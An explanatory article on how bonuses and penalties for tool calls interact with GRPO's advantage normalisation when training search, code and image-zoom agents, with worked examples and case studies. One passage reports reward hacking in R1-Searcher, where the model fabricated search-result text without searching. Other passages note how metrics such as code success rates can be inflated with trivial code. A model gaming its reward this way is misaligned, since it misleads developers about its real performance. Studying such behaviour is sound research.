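# Rewards and penalties for tool calls in reinforcement learning of reasoning agents

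## How tool-using models are trained, and what a reward for tool calls changes

Tool-using language models send requests to outside programs, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, while they work on a task. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

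Many recipes add a second term to the reward that either rewards the model for calling a tool or penalizes it for calling tools too often. The reward is meant to keep the model from guessing wrong when it could look something up, and the penalty is meant to save the search fees and waiting time of looking up what it already knows. The added term may be only a hundredth of the reward for a right answer, but on some training questions it still determines everything the model learns, because of the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

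### One question through training

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search and prints one of its successful attempts. The task was to name the city and state where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. The model first writes some reasoning, then a search query between two markers. When the software around the model detects the closing marker, it pauses the writing, runs the query and pastes the top passages into the text, and the model continues from there. The first search identifies Britney Spears, and the second finds her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. The model runs a third search, on the location of McComb, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". A short program compares this with the reference answer and awards 1 point. The algorithm skips the pasted passages when it updates the model, because the model did not write them.

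A *tool call* is a request to an outside program, and a *rollout* is a complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, calls, results and answer. The *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer and is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. For short factual answers, the usual test is *exact match*, which requires the answer to equal the reference after a program has normalised both texts, for instance by ignoring capitals. Researchers also use "exact match" to mean the share of answers on a test set that pass this test.

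The third search in the perfume rollout is a *redundant call*, one that adds nothing to what earlier calls in the same rollout returned. An *unnecessary call* is one that the model did not need in order to answer correctly. A model that remembered where Spears comes from would not have needed the second search either. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model checking its conclusion, which is reasonable, but we cannot tell from one rollout whether a call was a check or a waste.

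The outcome reward does not penalize extra searches. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time from memory and 61% of the time after a search, the search is worth making, and so is another that adds only 0.1 percentage points. Only a cap on calls, limited room for text, and misleading passages keep the number of searches down. It is therefore not very surprising that the number of searches rose during Jin and colleagues' training run, although their reward contained no term for searching.

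The same reward can also make a model stop calling tools. A model that has never used a tool well writes clumsy queries or code that crashes, so its rollouts with calls may fail more often than its rollouts from memory. Training makes whatever the failing rollouts contain less likely, including the calls. As calls become rarer, the model has fewer chances to make a good one, and once no rollout contains a call, the algorithm has nothing to compare that would show calling could help. This is more an argument about how training should behave than a documented result. Jin and colleagues offer only a related conjecture, that noisy search results may discourage a model from using what it retrieves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common precaution called a "cold start", in which developers train the model to imitate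 example rollouts with competent tool use before they begin reinforcement learning. Some teams skip this step.

A *call bonus*, extra reward for calling a tool, is another way to keep the model making calls through that early stage. A *call penalty* subtracts reward for calling a tool, or for calling it too often, to discourage calls that would otherwise not lower the reward. Either can be a *gated term*, which applies only when some condition holds, most often that the final answer is correct.

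### Where the size of the bonus or penalty disappears

One of the most common algorithms for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same question (64 in that work), and the algorithm gives each rollout an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

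The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. Every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the rollout gets the same advantage, so GRPO would reinforce the redundant third search for McComb as much as the two searches that found the answer. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same formula to models that use tools on mathematics problems, with a rule-based checker for the answers.

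Suppose all four rollouts in a group answer a hard question incorrectly, but two of them called a search engine and received a call bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two correct rollouts, two incorrect ones and no bonus would get the same advantages. Training therefore reinforces searching as strongly as it would have reinforced a solution, even though all the answers are wrong. Without the bonus, all four rewards would have been 0 and the group would have provided no training signal.

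If all four rollouts on an easy question are correct, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls, and the recipe subtracts 0.01 per call, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Their mean is 0.985 and their standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The rollout with three calls was correct and lost only 0.03 points, yet training discourages it more strongly than it discourages a wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong, where wrong answers get an advantage of −1.

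A line of algebra covers both cases. Let every rollout in the group have the same outcome reward c, and let the tool term add b for each call, so that a rollout with n calls has reward c + bn. Its distance from the group mean is b × (n − mean of n). The standard deviation of the rewards is the standard deviation of n times the size of b. Divide one by the other and both c and the size of b drop out:

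advantage = ± (n − mean of n) ÷ standard deviation of n

The sign is positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty. A bonus of either 0.001 or 10 would have given +1, +1, −1 and −1 in the all-wrong group.

Two implementation details barely change this result. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is a millionth, the bonus has to shrink to a few millionths before the constant weakens the push much. The paper also notes that the convention for the standard deviation matters. The figures above divide the sum of squared distances by the group size. Dividing by the group size minus one gives advantages of ±0.87 in the all-wrong group, and ±1.16 and ±0.39 in the all-correct one, but b still cancels. The size of b does matter if the algorithm only subtracts the mean and skips the division by the standard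 deviation. The all-wrong group would then have advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, and a smaller bonus would mean a weaker push.

The size of the bonus matters when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose a group has four rollouts, one correct with a search, one correct without, one wrong with a search and one wrong without, and searching adds a bonus of 0.1. Their advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, so correctness dominates and searching makes a difference of only 0.2. With a bonus of 0.01, that difference falls to 0.02. Lowering the bonus as a precaution therefore helps in mixed groups, but not in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

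How often groups are uniform depends on how hard the questions are for the model and on how many rollouts it makes. A model that is right 90% of the time will get every answer right in about two-thirds of groups of four, but in only about one in a thousand groups of 64. Large groups do not remove the effect entirely, because it grows gradually as a group gets closer to uniform. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group with 63 correct rollouts and one wrong one, a penalty of 0.01 per call lowers the advantage by about 0.08 per call, four times as much as in an evenly split group.

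### Adding, multiplying and gating

Both examples added the tool term to the outcome reward. Two other ways of combining them are also common. The outcome reward, O, is 1 or 0. The tool term, T, is 0.1 for a rollout with a call in the hard question and −0.01 times the number of calls in the easy one.

| Form | Reward | Four wrong rollouts, two with a call | Four correct rollouts, 0 to 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
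| Added | O + T | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Multiplied | O × (1 + T) | all 0, no push | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Gated on a correct answer | O + T if correct, otherwise O | all 0, no push | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Multiplying and gating both fix the all-wrong example, since a wrong rollout earns 0 however many calls it made. Neither changes the all-correct example, where every rollout satisfies the condition, so the penalty applies in full and normalisation amplifies it as before. A call bonus gated on a correct answer has the corresponding weakness. In an all-correct group, it still favours rollouts that called a tool, although the others answered correctly without one. Preventing this requires a condition on the whole group. In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) give successful rollouts that searched a bonus only if no rollout without a search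 succeeded.

Lin and colleagues' survey lists working systems of each kind. MAO-ARAG, a planner that assigns parts of a question to helper agents such as query rewriters and retrievers, uses the added form. Its reward is an answer score minus a weighted cost penalty and a penalty for bad formatting. (MAO-ARAG is trained with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group, so the cancellation above does not carry over directly.) ReasonRAG, which scores the intermediate steps of a search, uses the multiplied form. It simulates several continuations of the rollout and multiplies the value of each by a decay factor raised to the number of steps it took. With a factor of 0.9, a correct answer would be worth 0.81 after two steps and about 0.66 after four, and a continuation with zero value would still be worth zero at any length.

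IKEA, which is meant to make a model rely on its own knowledge when that is enough, makes the tool-call term of the reward depend on correctness. A correct answer earns a bonus that shrinks with every search and reaches zero at the maximum number allowed. A wrong answer earns nothing extra if the model didn't search, and a small amount, which the survey describes as a penalty, if it did. In a group of four wrong answers, two of them with searches, the rewards would differ only by this amount. GRPO would turn that difference into advantages of +1 and −1 however small it was, so only the sign of the amount would matter.

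When the outcome score O is either 1 or 0, the multiplied and gated forms give the same reward, because O × (1 + T) equals O + T when O is 1 and equals 0 when O is 0. They differ under other scoring rules. If answers can earn partial credit, multiplication scales the tool term T with the answer's score, whereas a gate needs a threshold at which the term starts to apply. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, multiplication reverses the tool term's effect on wrong rollouts. A wrong rollout with a 10% call bonus scores −1.1 and one without it scores −1, so the bonus discourages calls, and a penalty would encourage them.

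A blunter fix is to discard questions on which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, and sample others in their place. Lin and colleagues describe a descendant of GRPO, called DAPO, that does this. It removes both examples, but the filter has to check whether the answers are correct. If it checked only whether total rewards differed, it would keep both groups, because the tool term makes their rewards differ. Discarding these questions also removes a call penalty from the ones the model always gets right, where saving calls is least likely to reduce accuracy.

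### Why a fixed payment per call can change the best behaviour

Extra rewards caused this kind of problem long before anyone used them to train language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a toy example. A bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 at the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction to speed up learning. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so a bicycle that circles forever gains more points than one that reaches the goal. The slides also describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

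Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential; for a language model the state is everything in the rollout so far. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, pay

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, says how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, and is 1 if they count equally. Adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies, the behaviours with the highest expected reward, exactly as it was, whatever potential the designer chose. The theorem also has a converse: any other extra payment may make an inferior behaviour optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

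When γ is 1, each step adds the new potential and subtracts the old one, so the intermediate terms cancel and the shaping rewards over a rollout sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). The start is the same for all rollouts on a question. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the end must have potential zero in tasks of finite length. Every rollout on a question therefore receives the same total shaping reward, so their ranking cannot change.

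A fixed reward of b per tool call adds bn to the score of a rollout with n calls, so the total depends on what the model did. Potential-based shaping can also add b per call if the potential is set to b times the number of calls so far, but the potential must drop to zero when the model answers, so the last step takes back the whole bn. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that potentials over counts of past actions preserve the optimal policy. That proof does not cover a fixed reward per call, because the model keeps the bn. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that repeated bonuses per step can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish, and adds that even a one-time bonus can change which attempts score best.

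If GRPO gives each rollout one total score, as described above, and the safe form's shaping rewards add up to the same total in every rollout, then subtracting the group mean removes them. A term that fully satisfies the theorem would therefore have no effect here; it could only help an algorithm that assigns credit step by step. *TACO* (2026) uses the safe form anyway. It tests how correct the model's answer would be before and after a tool branch and uses the difference as the reward. With scores of 1 and 0, a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one receives 1, and a call that changes nothing receives 0. Because GRPO normalises the result and the test only approximates the true value of a state, *TACO* presents the theorem as an argument for the soundness of the design, not as a guarantee.

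Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p from memory and q after one tool call, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With the outcome reward alone, calling is better when q is greater than p. With an added bonus of 0.1 for the call, calling is better when q + 0.1 is greater than p, so a search that lowers the chance of success from 80% to 75% still has the higher expected reward. If every call earns the bonus, without limit, ten calls and a wrong answer earn as much as a right answer from memory. A penalty of 0.01 per call shifts the choice less, discouraging only calls that raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

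The penalty has a much stronger effect under GRPO. Suppose the model's accuracy is 90% without a call (p) and 95% with one (q), each group has two rollouts with one call and two without, and the penalty of 0.01 applies only to correct answers. Calling has the higher expected reward, 0.94 against 0.90. But in 73% of groups all four answers are correct, and the rollouts with a call then get an advantage of −1 while the others get +1. Averaged over all possible group outcomes, the advantage of rollouts with a call is about 1.35 lower than that of rollouts without one. Without the penalty, it would be about 0.11 higher. In this made-up example, training pushes the model away from calling even though calling has the higher expected reward, and the model loses five percentage points of accuracy to avoid a penalty of 0.01.

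*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that gradually shrinks the extra reward during training, so that the original optimum holds again by the end. Under GRPO, the shrinking has almost no effect in a uniform group, because a bonus of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.001 produce the same advantages. The push towards tool calls in such a group therefore stays at full strength until the bonus is practically zero.

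## A bonus for searching: Pangu DeepDiver

In May 2025, researchers at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab released DeepDiver, a recipe for training small language models to answer hard questions by searching the live web. It gives a bonus for searching only when the answer is correct and no rollout solved the question without searching. Under GRPO, this bonus has almost no effect. The trained models did search much more than before, so another part of the recipe probably caused the increase.

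Shi and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Huawei's Pangu-7B-Reasoner. They built a new question set, WebPuzzle, because models can answer many of the usual Wikipedia-based questions from memory. A language model generated about 24,000 training questions from web pages, and five human annotators prepared 275 test questions. Some questions require facts from several pages, such as how much an adult 125 cm tall had to pay for a night ticket to a Halloween event at an amusement park in Shenzhen on 31 October 2024 (149 yuan). Others are riddles that describe something through obscured clues, such as a Chinese social media app that gained "refugee" users because of a US government ban (Xiaohongshu, or Rednote).

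To measure difficulty, the researchers gave each question four times to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. They called a question easy if R1 answered it correctly all four times, medium if two or three times, hard if once and an outlier if never. They chose 7,000 training questions, including only 200 easy ones and 1,000 outliers. They wanted to avoid questions on which every rollout scores zero.

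In a cold start, the models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses to 5,500 examples, 2,000 of them from WebPuzzle. They were then trained with GRPO on the other 5,000 questions, with 14 rollouts per question. Each rollout could include up to seven rounds of searching, with one to five queries per round. A commercial search engine returned the top two results for each query.

A language model graded the answers. Early in training, it marked each answer from 1 to 10, and the outcome reward was 1 for a mark of 6 or more and 0 otherwise. Later, a stricter grader judged each answer three times against the reference answer and a checklist, and the reward was 1 if at least two judgments were favourable and 0 otherwise.

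### Why the bonus cancels out

Let S be 1 if a rollout searched and 0 if it did not, and let C be 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if it was not. The bonus applies to a group when both of these conditions hold:

- every rollout with S = 0 has C = 0
- at least one rollout has S = 1 and C = 1

Each rollout in the group with S = 1 and C = 1 then receives 1.0 on top of its rewards for accuracy and correct formatting.

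Suppose a group has eight rollouts. Three did not search and are wrong. Five searched, and two of those are right. Ignoring formatting, the rewards without the bonus are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. With the bonus, the rewards are two 2s and six 0s. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

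The same thing happens in every group that qualifies. No rollout succeeded without searching, so every success gets the bonus, which doubles the outcome reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of two. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this cancellation, which is a deduction from their formulas for the bonus and the advantage.

In the groups where it applies, the search bonus does reduce the weight of formatting relative to correctness. Shi and colleagues mention a format reward but do not give its size, so this example assumes 0.5. In a new group of eight rollouts, one of the two correct rollouts and three of the six wrong ones are well formatted. Without the bonus, the advantages are +2 and +1 for the correct rollouts with good and bad formatting, and 0 and −1 for the wrong ones. With the bonus, they become about +1.94, +1.39, −0.28 and −0.83, so good formatting raises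 the advantage by about 0.55 instead of 1. Halving the format reward to 0.25 and dropping the bonus would produce exactly the same advantages.

GRPO also includes a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Shi and colleagues apply it outside the reward, so the bonus doesn't change the penalty's relative weight either.

The first condition also holds automatically when every rollout in a group searched, because there are then no rollouts with S = 0. A question that the model could easily answer from memory therefore qualifies for the bonus if the model searches on every attempt. If the algorithm used the raw rewards, a model could double its reward on such questions by adding an unnecessary search to every rollout. GRPO removes both this incentive and the intended one.

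The outcome reward already favours searching in the groups the bonus was designed for. In the first example, the average advantage is +0.35 for the five rollouts that searched and −0.58 for the three that did not. Searching becomes more likely even without the bonus, because it led to right answers.

### What made the models search more

Both models became more accurate and searched more after reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of search rounds per question in brackets. "Before" means after the cold start but before reinforcement learning.

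| Test set | Qwen before | Qwen after | Pangu before | Pangu after | DeepSeek-R1 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebPuzzle | 27.9 (1.85) | 37.6 (2.51) | 30.3 (1.84) | 38.1 (2.89) | 37.1 (1.48) |
| C-SimpleQA-500 | 75.5 (1.35) | 81.9 (1.90) | 78.1 (1.37) | 83.7 (2.61) | 84.8 (1.17) |
| FRAMES-zh-230 | 35.1 (1.73) | 44.5 (2.57) | 38.4 (1.84) | 52.3 (3.05) | 65.8 (1.31) |
| Bamboogle-zh-71 | 48.4 (1.24) | 63.4 (2.07) | 59.2 (1.49) | 69.5 (2.72) | 79.3 (1.23) |

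C-SimpleQA consists of simpler factual questions, while FRAMES and Bamboogle require the model to combine several facts. All the tests were in Chinese.

On WebPuzzle, the small trained models slightly outperformed DeepSeek-R1 but used far more searches. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the other three test sets, by a wide margin on FRAMES. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the knowledge stored in the larger model. When they removed the questions that both models could answer without searching, DeepDiver outperformed DeepSeek-R1 on every test set, including by 5.1 points on WebPuzzle.

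In this version, Shi and colleagues never trained a model without the search bonus, so they did not measure its effect. Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference as *DeepDiver*. Its abstract credits a "well designed RL procedure" and does not mention the bonus.

Shi and colleagues did test the graders. After 80 training steps with the loose grader, Qwen scored 29.1% on WebPuzzle, only 1.2 points above its score after the cold start. Forty more steps with the strict grader raised its score to 37.6%. Forty more with the loose grader instead left its WebPuzzle score almost unchanged and lowered its FRAMES score by 7 points. So most of Qwen's gain on WebPuzzle came after the grader changed, and they describe no change to the bonus at that point. Some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to the test, because the strict grader also scored the final evaluation.

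To separate the effect of the questions from that of the training method, the researchers trained a second version of each model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses on the cold-start examples and the questions used for reinforcement learning. The Qwen version reached 29.8% on WebPuzzle with 1.75 search rounds, slightly fewer than after the cold start alone. The increase in searching therefore came from reinforcement learning, not the extra questions, and in qualifying groups the outcome reward produced the preference for searching.

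Shi and colleagues themselves emphasise the questions and the live web. They argue that noisy and conflicting pages force a model to check what it finds, and that training on Wikipedia doesn't. As evidence, they tested DeepDiver in English against two models trained on Wikipedia-based questions, DeepResearcher and the model that Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained in *R1-Searcher*. On an English translation of WebPuzzle, DeepDiver answered 26.1% correctly with 14.7 queries per question. DeepResearcher managed 15.0% with 7.5 queries, and R1-Searcher 13.7% with 1.9. (These are individual queries, several of which can belong to one search round.)

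The gap is large, but the three models differ in much more than their training environment. DeepDiver, for example, had a cold start from DeepSeek-R1's responses and could send five queries at once. The title of the DeepResearcher paper also refers to training in "real-world environments", so a cleaner environment is a doubtful explanation for that model's lower count. Shi and colleagues do not report training the same model with the same reward on a fixed collection of pages, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the live web.

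The extra searches improved accuracy much less on the Wikipedia-based tests. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, DeepDiver made 10.4 queries per question and reached 58.4% accuracy, while R1-Searcher made 2.3 and reached 57.9%. Those accuracies are averages over three graders, one from each project, and the scores varied widely by grader. With DeepDiver's grader, DeepDiver scored 64.3% and R1-Searcher 56.7%, but with R1-Searcher's grader, DeepDiver scored 44.0% and R1-Searcher 54.7%.

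### More searching on hard questions, and on easy ones

Shi and colleagues aimed for "search intensity scaling", in which a model searches more when a question demands more. They report that DeepDiver averaged 2.34 search rounds on WebPuzzle's easy and medium questions, with 55.6% accuracy, and 2.60 rounds on the hard questions and outliers, with 27.9% accuracy.

This is a modest increase, and models without DeepDiver's reinforcement learning showed a similar one. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.30 rounds to 1.58, and the Qwen model trained only to imitate R1 went from 1.62 to 1.83. DeepDiver and these two models all added between 0.2 and 0.3 rounds on the harder questions. DeepDiver's training raised the number of searches at every level of difficulty but didn't make that number noticeably more sensitive to difficulty.

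On the simpler questions in C-SimpleQA, Pangu's search rounds also rose, by about 90%, a larger proportional increase than on any of the harder sets. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points, so each additional correct answer took about 22 extra search rounds, compared with about 13 on WebPuzzle and 9 on FRAMES. Shi and colleagues list over-searching as a limitation and note that DeepDiver makes significantly more search calls than other models even on simple tasks.

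Neither the outcome reward nor the bonus discourages this, since both ignore any search after the first.

Searching more does not guarantee good answers, either. Before any of this training, Pangu averaged 3.80 search rounds on WebPuzzle when the researchers prompted it to search, compared with 2.89 for the finished model, but it answered only 20.4% of the questions correctly. The number of searches and the reward rose together during reinforcement learning, but the model may also have been learning to write better queries and use the results better.

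### Rewarding the first search, or every later one

A simpler bonus can address a different problem, that a model may never start searching. Song and colleagues replaced the cold start with a short first stage of reinforcement learning on 350 questions of medium difficulty. A rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and another 0.5 for correct format, whether or not its answer was right. Additional searches, up to the maximum of eight, earned nothing more, and even a nonsensical query earned the full search bonus.

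In the second stage, with 8,148 questions, they dropped the search reward and scored the answer by its overlap with the reference answer:

answer reward = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A fully correct answer scores 1. A formatting error now cost 2 points, twice as much as a perfect answer could earn.

Song and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stopped using retrieval entirely when they left out the first stage, which is the failure that call bonuses are supposed to prevent. They report this problem only for Llama and give no accuracy figure for the run.

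The severe format penalty may have contributed. Suppose a model would score 0.3 on average from memory and 0.6 after a properly formatted search. If it gets the format of the query wrong, it still answers from memory but loses 2 points, for an average of −1.7. Searching then raises its average score only if fewer than about 13% of its queries are malformed. A model that has not yet learned the format would score higher by never searching, and the first stage gives it a chance to learn while mistakes are penalized lightly. Song and colleagues do not test this explanation.

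Song and colleagues' models did not end up searching excessively. In Shi and colleagues' English tests, R1-Searcher averaged 1.9 to 2.3 queries per question, the fewest of the three models. In the second stage of training, when searching itself earned no reward, the Qwen model searched less when Song and colleagues replaced the hardest training questions with medium ones, and its average accuracy was 58.8% instead of 60.8%. This supports the view that hard questions and an outcome reward can increase searching without a bonus.

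Song and colleagues did encounter reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well that its developers did not intend. In some rollouts, the model wrote the "external documents" itself, including the markers for search results, without first issuing a search query. The researchers responded with a format rule against this. They do not say in which stage the behaviour appeared, so it may have been unrelated to the search reward.

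Dao and Le (2025) instead rewarded persistence in *ReZero*. To encourage the model to try again after an unsuccessful search, they gave it extra reward for each search after the first, as long as the rollout contained a final answer between the required markers. The answer did not have to be correct, and the first search did not have to fail. The perfume rollout from *Search-R1* would have earned this reward twice, the second time for its redundant search.

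This condition stops a model from collecting rewards by searching forever without answering, but the reward could still favour extra searches when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose four rollouts give wrong answers after one, two, three and four searches. With a fixed reward for each retry, GRPO would give them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training would most strongly reinforce the rollout with the most searches.

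Dao and Le suggest that the reward "could potentially diminish" with each further retry, but they don't make this a fixed part of the formula. If each retry earned half as much as the one before, the advantages would be about −1.59, −0.09, +0.65 and +1.03. The fourth search would add less than half as much to the advantage as it does with a fixed reward, but the rollout with the most searches would still have the highest advantage.

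In Dao and Le's experiment, the model trained with the retry reward reached a peak accuracy of 46.88% on 32 held-out passages, compared with 25% for a model trained without it. The difference is 7 passages, which is encouraging but a small basis for a general claim. Accuracy later fell to 0% in both runs, so the retry reward can't be the only cause of the collapse. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the reward led the model to repeat searches unnecessarily.

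## A bonus for running code or image tools: ASPO and ToolsRL

Models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter often reason in text almost to the end and run code only for the last calculation. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, wanted the model to run code earlier so that it could try out ideas. They first added a bonus for early code to the reward, and training collapsed. They then changed the advantage instead of the reward. The model ran code much earlier and more than twice as often, but it did not become more accurate.

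### Why Lin and Xu changed the advantage

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Let p be the number of tokens before a rollout's first code call. In the first version, each rollout that was correct and contained code received

reward = 1 + δ × (p − mean of p) ÷ standard deviation of p

with limits on how large the fraction could get. The means cover only the correct rollouts with code in the same group. A negative δ takes reward away from late calls and gives it to early ones.

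When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's normalization cancels the size of δ, as it would for any bonus. Training then discourages about half of the correct solutions only because they ran code later than the others. Lin and Xu attribute the collapse to this effect. They add that in other groups the standard deviation of the rewards varies, so the effect of the same bonus differs from question to question.

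One detail of this explanation is puzzling because Lin and Xu trained with DAPO, whose filter normally removes all-correct groups. Those groups could do damage only if the filter was off or compared total rewards instead of answers.

Their replacement, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), first computes the advantage A from correctness alone. For each correct rollout with code, it then sets

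advantage = A + clip(δ × (p − mean of p) ÷ mean length, −kA, +kA)

The mean length is the average number of tokens in the group's correct rollouts with code, and "clip" keeps the adjustment between −kA and +kA. Lin and Xu tried a conservative setting, with δ = −2 and k = 0.7, and an aggressive one, with δ = −2.5 and k = 0.9.

For example, a group of eight rollouts might have four correct ones, so A is 1 for each of those. The four average 8,000 tokens and first run code after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. The conservative setting gives adjustments of +0.5, +0.25, 0 and −0.75, and the clip changes the last one to −0.7. The final advantages are 1.5, 1.25, 1.0 and 0.3. Training still reinforces the solution that ran code latest, but less than it reinforces the other three.

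Because k is below 1, the adjustment cannot make the advantage of a correct answer in a mixed group negative. If every answer is correct, A is 0, so both limits are 0 and the adjustment disappears. ASPO therefore has no effect on the questions where the early-code reward was most harmful. *AdaTIR* (2026) puts the same kind of limit on a term meant to make tool use more efficient.

Lin and Xu measured ASPO's effect on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. With ASPO, the first code call came about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000. The average number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and nearly every response contained code. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the responses contained more than 20. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the model trained without ASPO.

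The formula doesn't reward a second call, or even calling over not calling. In the example above, a correct rollout without code keeps its advantage of 1.0, while the one with late code drops to 0.3. The extra rounds are therefore a side effect of running code early, perhaps because a model that begins with code has more of its response left in which to use it again.

Lin and Xu read many of the responses and found no trivial code that the model had inserted just to satisfy the incentive. The share of code that ran without errors also held steady. The extra calls seem to have been real work, but on this test they didn't lead to more correct answers.

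Having an interpreter did appear to help. Of 512 hard problems, with 256 attempts at each, 15.4% were solved only by the tool-using model and 1.8% only by a text-only model. Part of that gap may come from reinforcement learning, since the text-only model was the original Qwen3-8B, without this additional training.

### Penalizing code that crashes

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) tested a penalty for code that fails to run, after noticing that correct answers tended to come with code that ran. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they subtracted 0.5 from any response containing code that failed. The penalty did not improve accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they left it out of their main experiments. They suspect it encouraged very simple code, which rarely crashes but also rarely solves the problem.

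A model can also avoid the penalty by not writing code. Suppose half of its programs crash, so a response with code loses 0.25 points on average. A correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, so writing code increases the expected reward only if it raises accuracy by more than 12.5 percentage points. A model that is still learning to write working code may not gain that much accuracy from it.

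The outcome reward alone, with no reward or penalty for code, was enough to raise the share of responses containing code from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and a growing share of that code ran correctly. Li and colleagues got more from raising the limit on calls from one to two per response, which increased average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened each training step from 237 to 288 seconds.

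*CodeDance* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images with code, reports more success with a penalty of the same size. It subtracts 0.5 for each turn in which code fails and computes a separate advantage for each turn, normalised over the whole training batch. According to the paper, this helps prevent the model's outputs from becoming too uniform during training. Where the penalty is applied may explain some of the difference, since Li and colleagues' version lowers the advantage of every token in the response, including any sound reasoning after the crash.

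*Tool-R1* (2025) instead rewards the share of a model's code blocks that are valid Python and the share that run without errors. Both shares are easy to inflate with trivial code. If a rollout's only code block crashes, its success rate is zero, but adding nine blocks that each contain one print statement would raise the rate to 90%.

### DeepEyes: a bonus for zooming in

Image tools raise the question of whether the model needs the tool at all, because it has already seen the whole picture. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, to zoom in on details. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and the software returns an enlarged crop of that region. In early attempts, the model was reluctant to zoom and often picked poor regions. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a gated call bonus:

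reward = accuracy + format + bonus, if the answer is correct and the rollout contains at least one zoom

A second zoom earns no further bonus. This scheme was compared with no bonus and with a bonus that did not depend on the answer. The tests, V\* and two versions of HR-Bench, contain questions about small details in large images, and scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
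|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Zoom tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom tool, bonus for any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom tool, bonus only if correct | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| Text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the unconditional bonus, it kept zooming at a low, constant rate, and with the conditional one it gradually zoomed more. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a tool reward has to depend on a correct answer.

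The table supports them, but the run without a bonus is a poor baseline. That model ended up not zooming, and neither did the model trained on text reasoning alone. Yet the model without a bonus scored 22 points lower than the text-only model on HR-Bench 4K and fell below the original model. The lack of zooming can't explain that, so something else must have gone wrong in that run. Compared with the text-only model, DeepEyes scored 1.6 points higher on V\*, 0.3 lower on HR-Bench 4K and 11.8 higher on HR-Bench 8K, which has the largest images.

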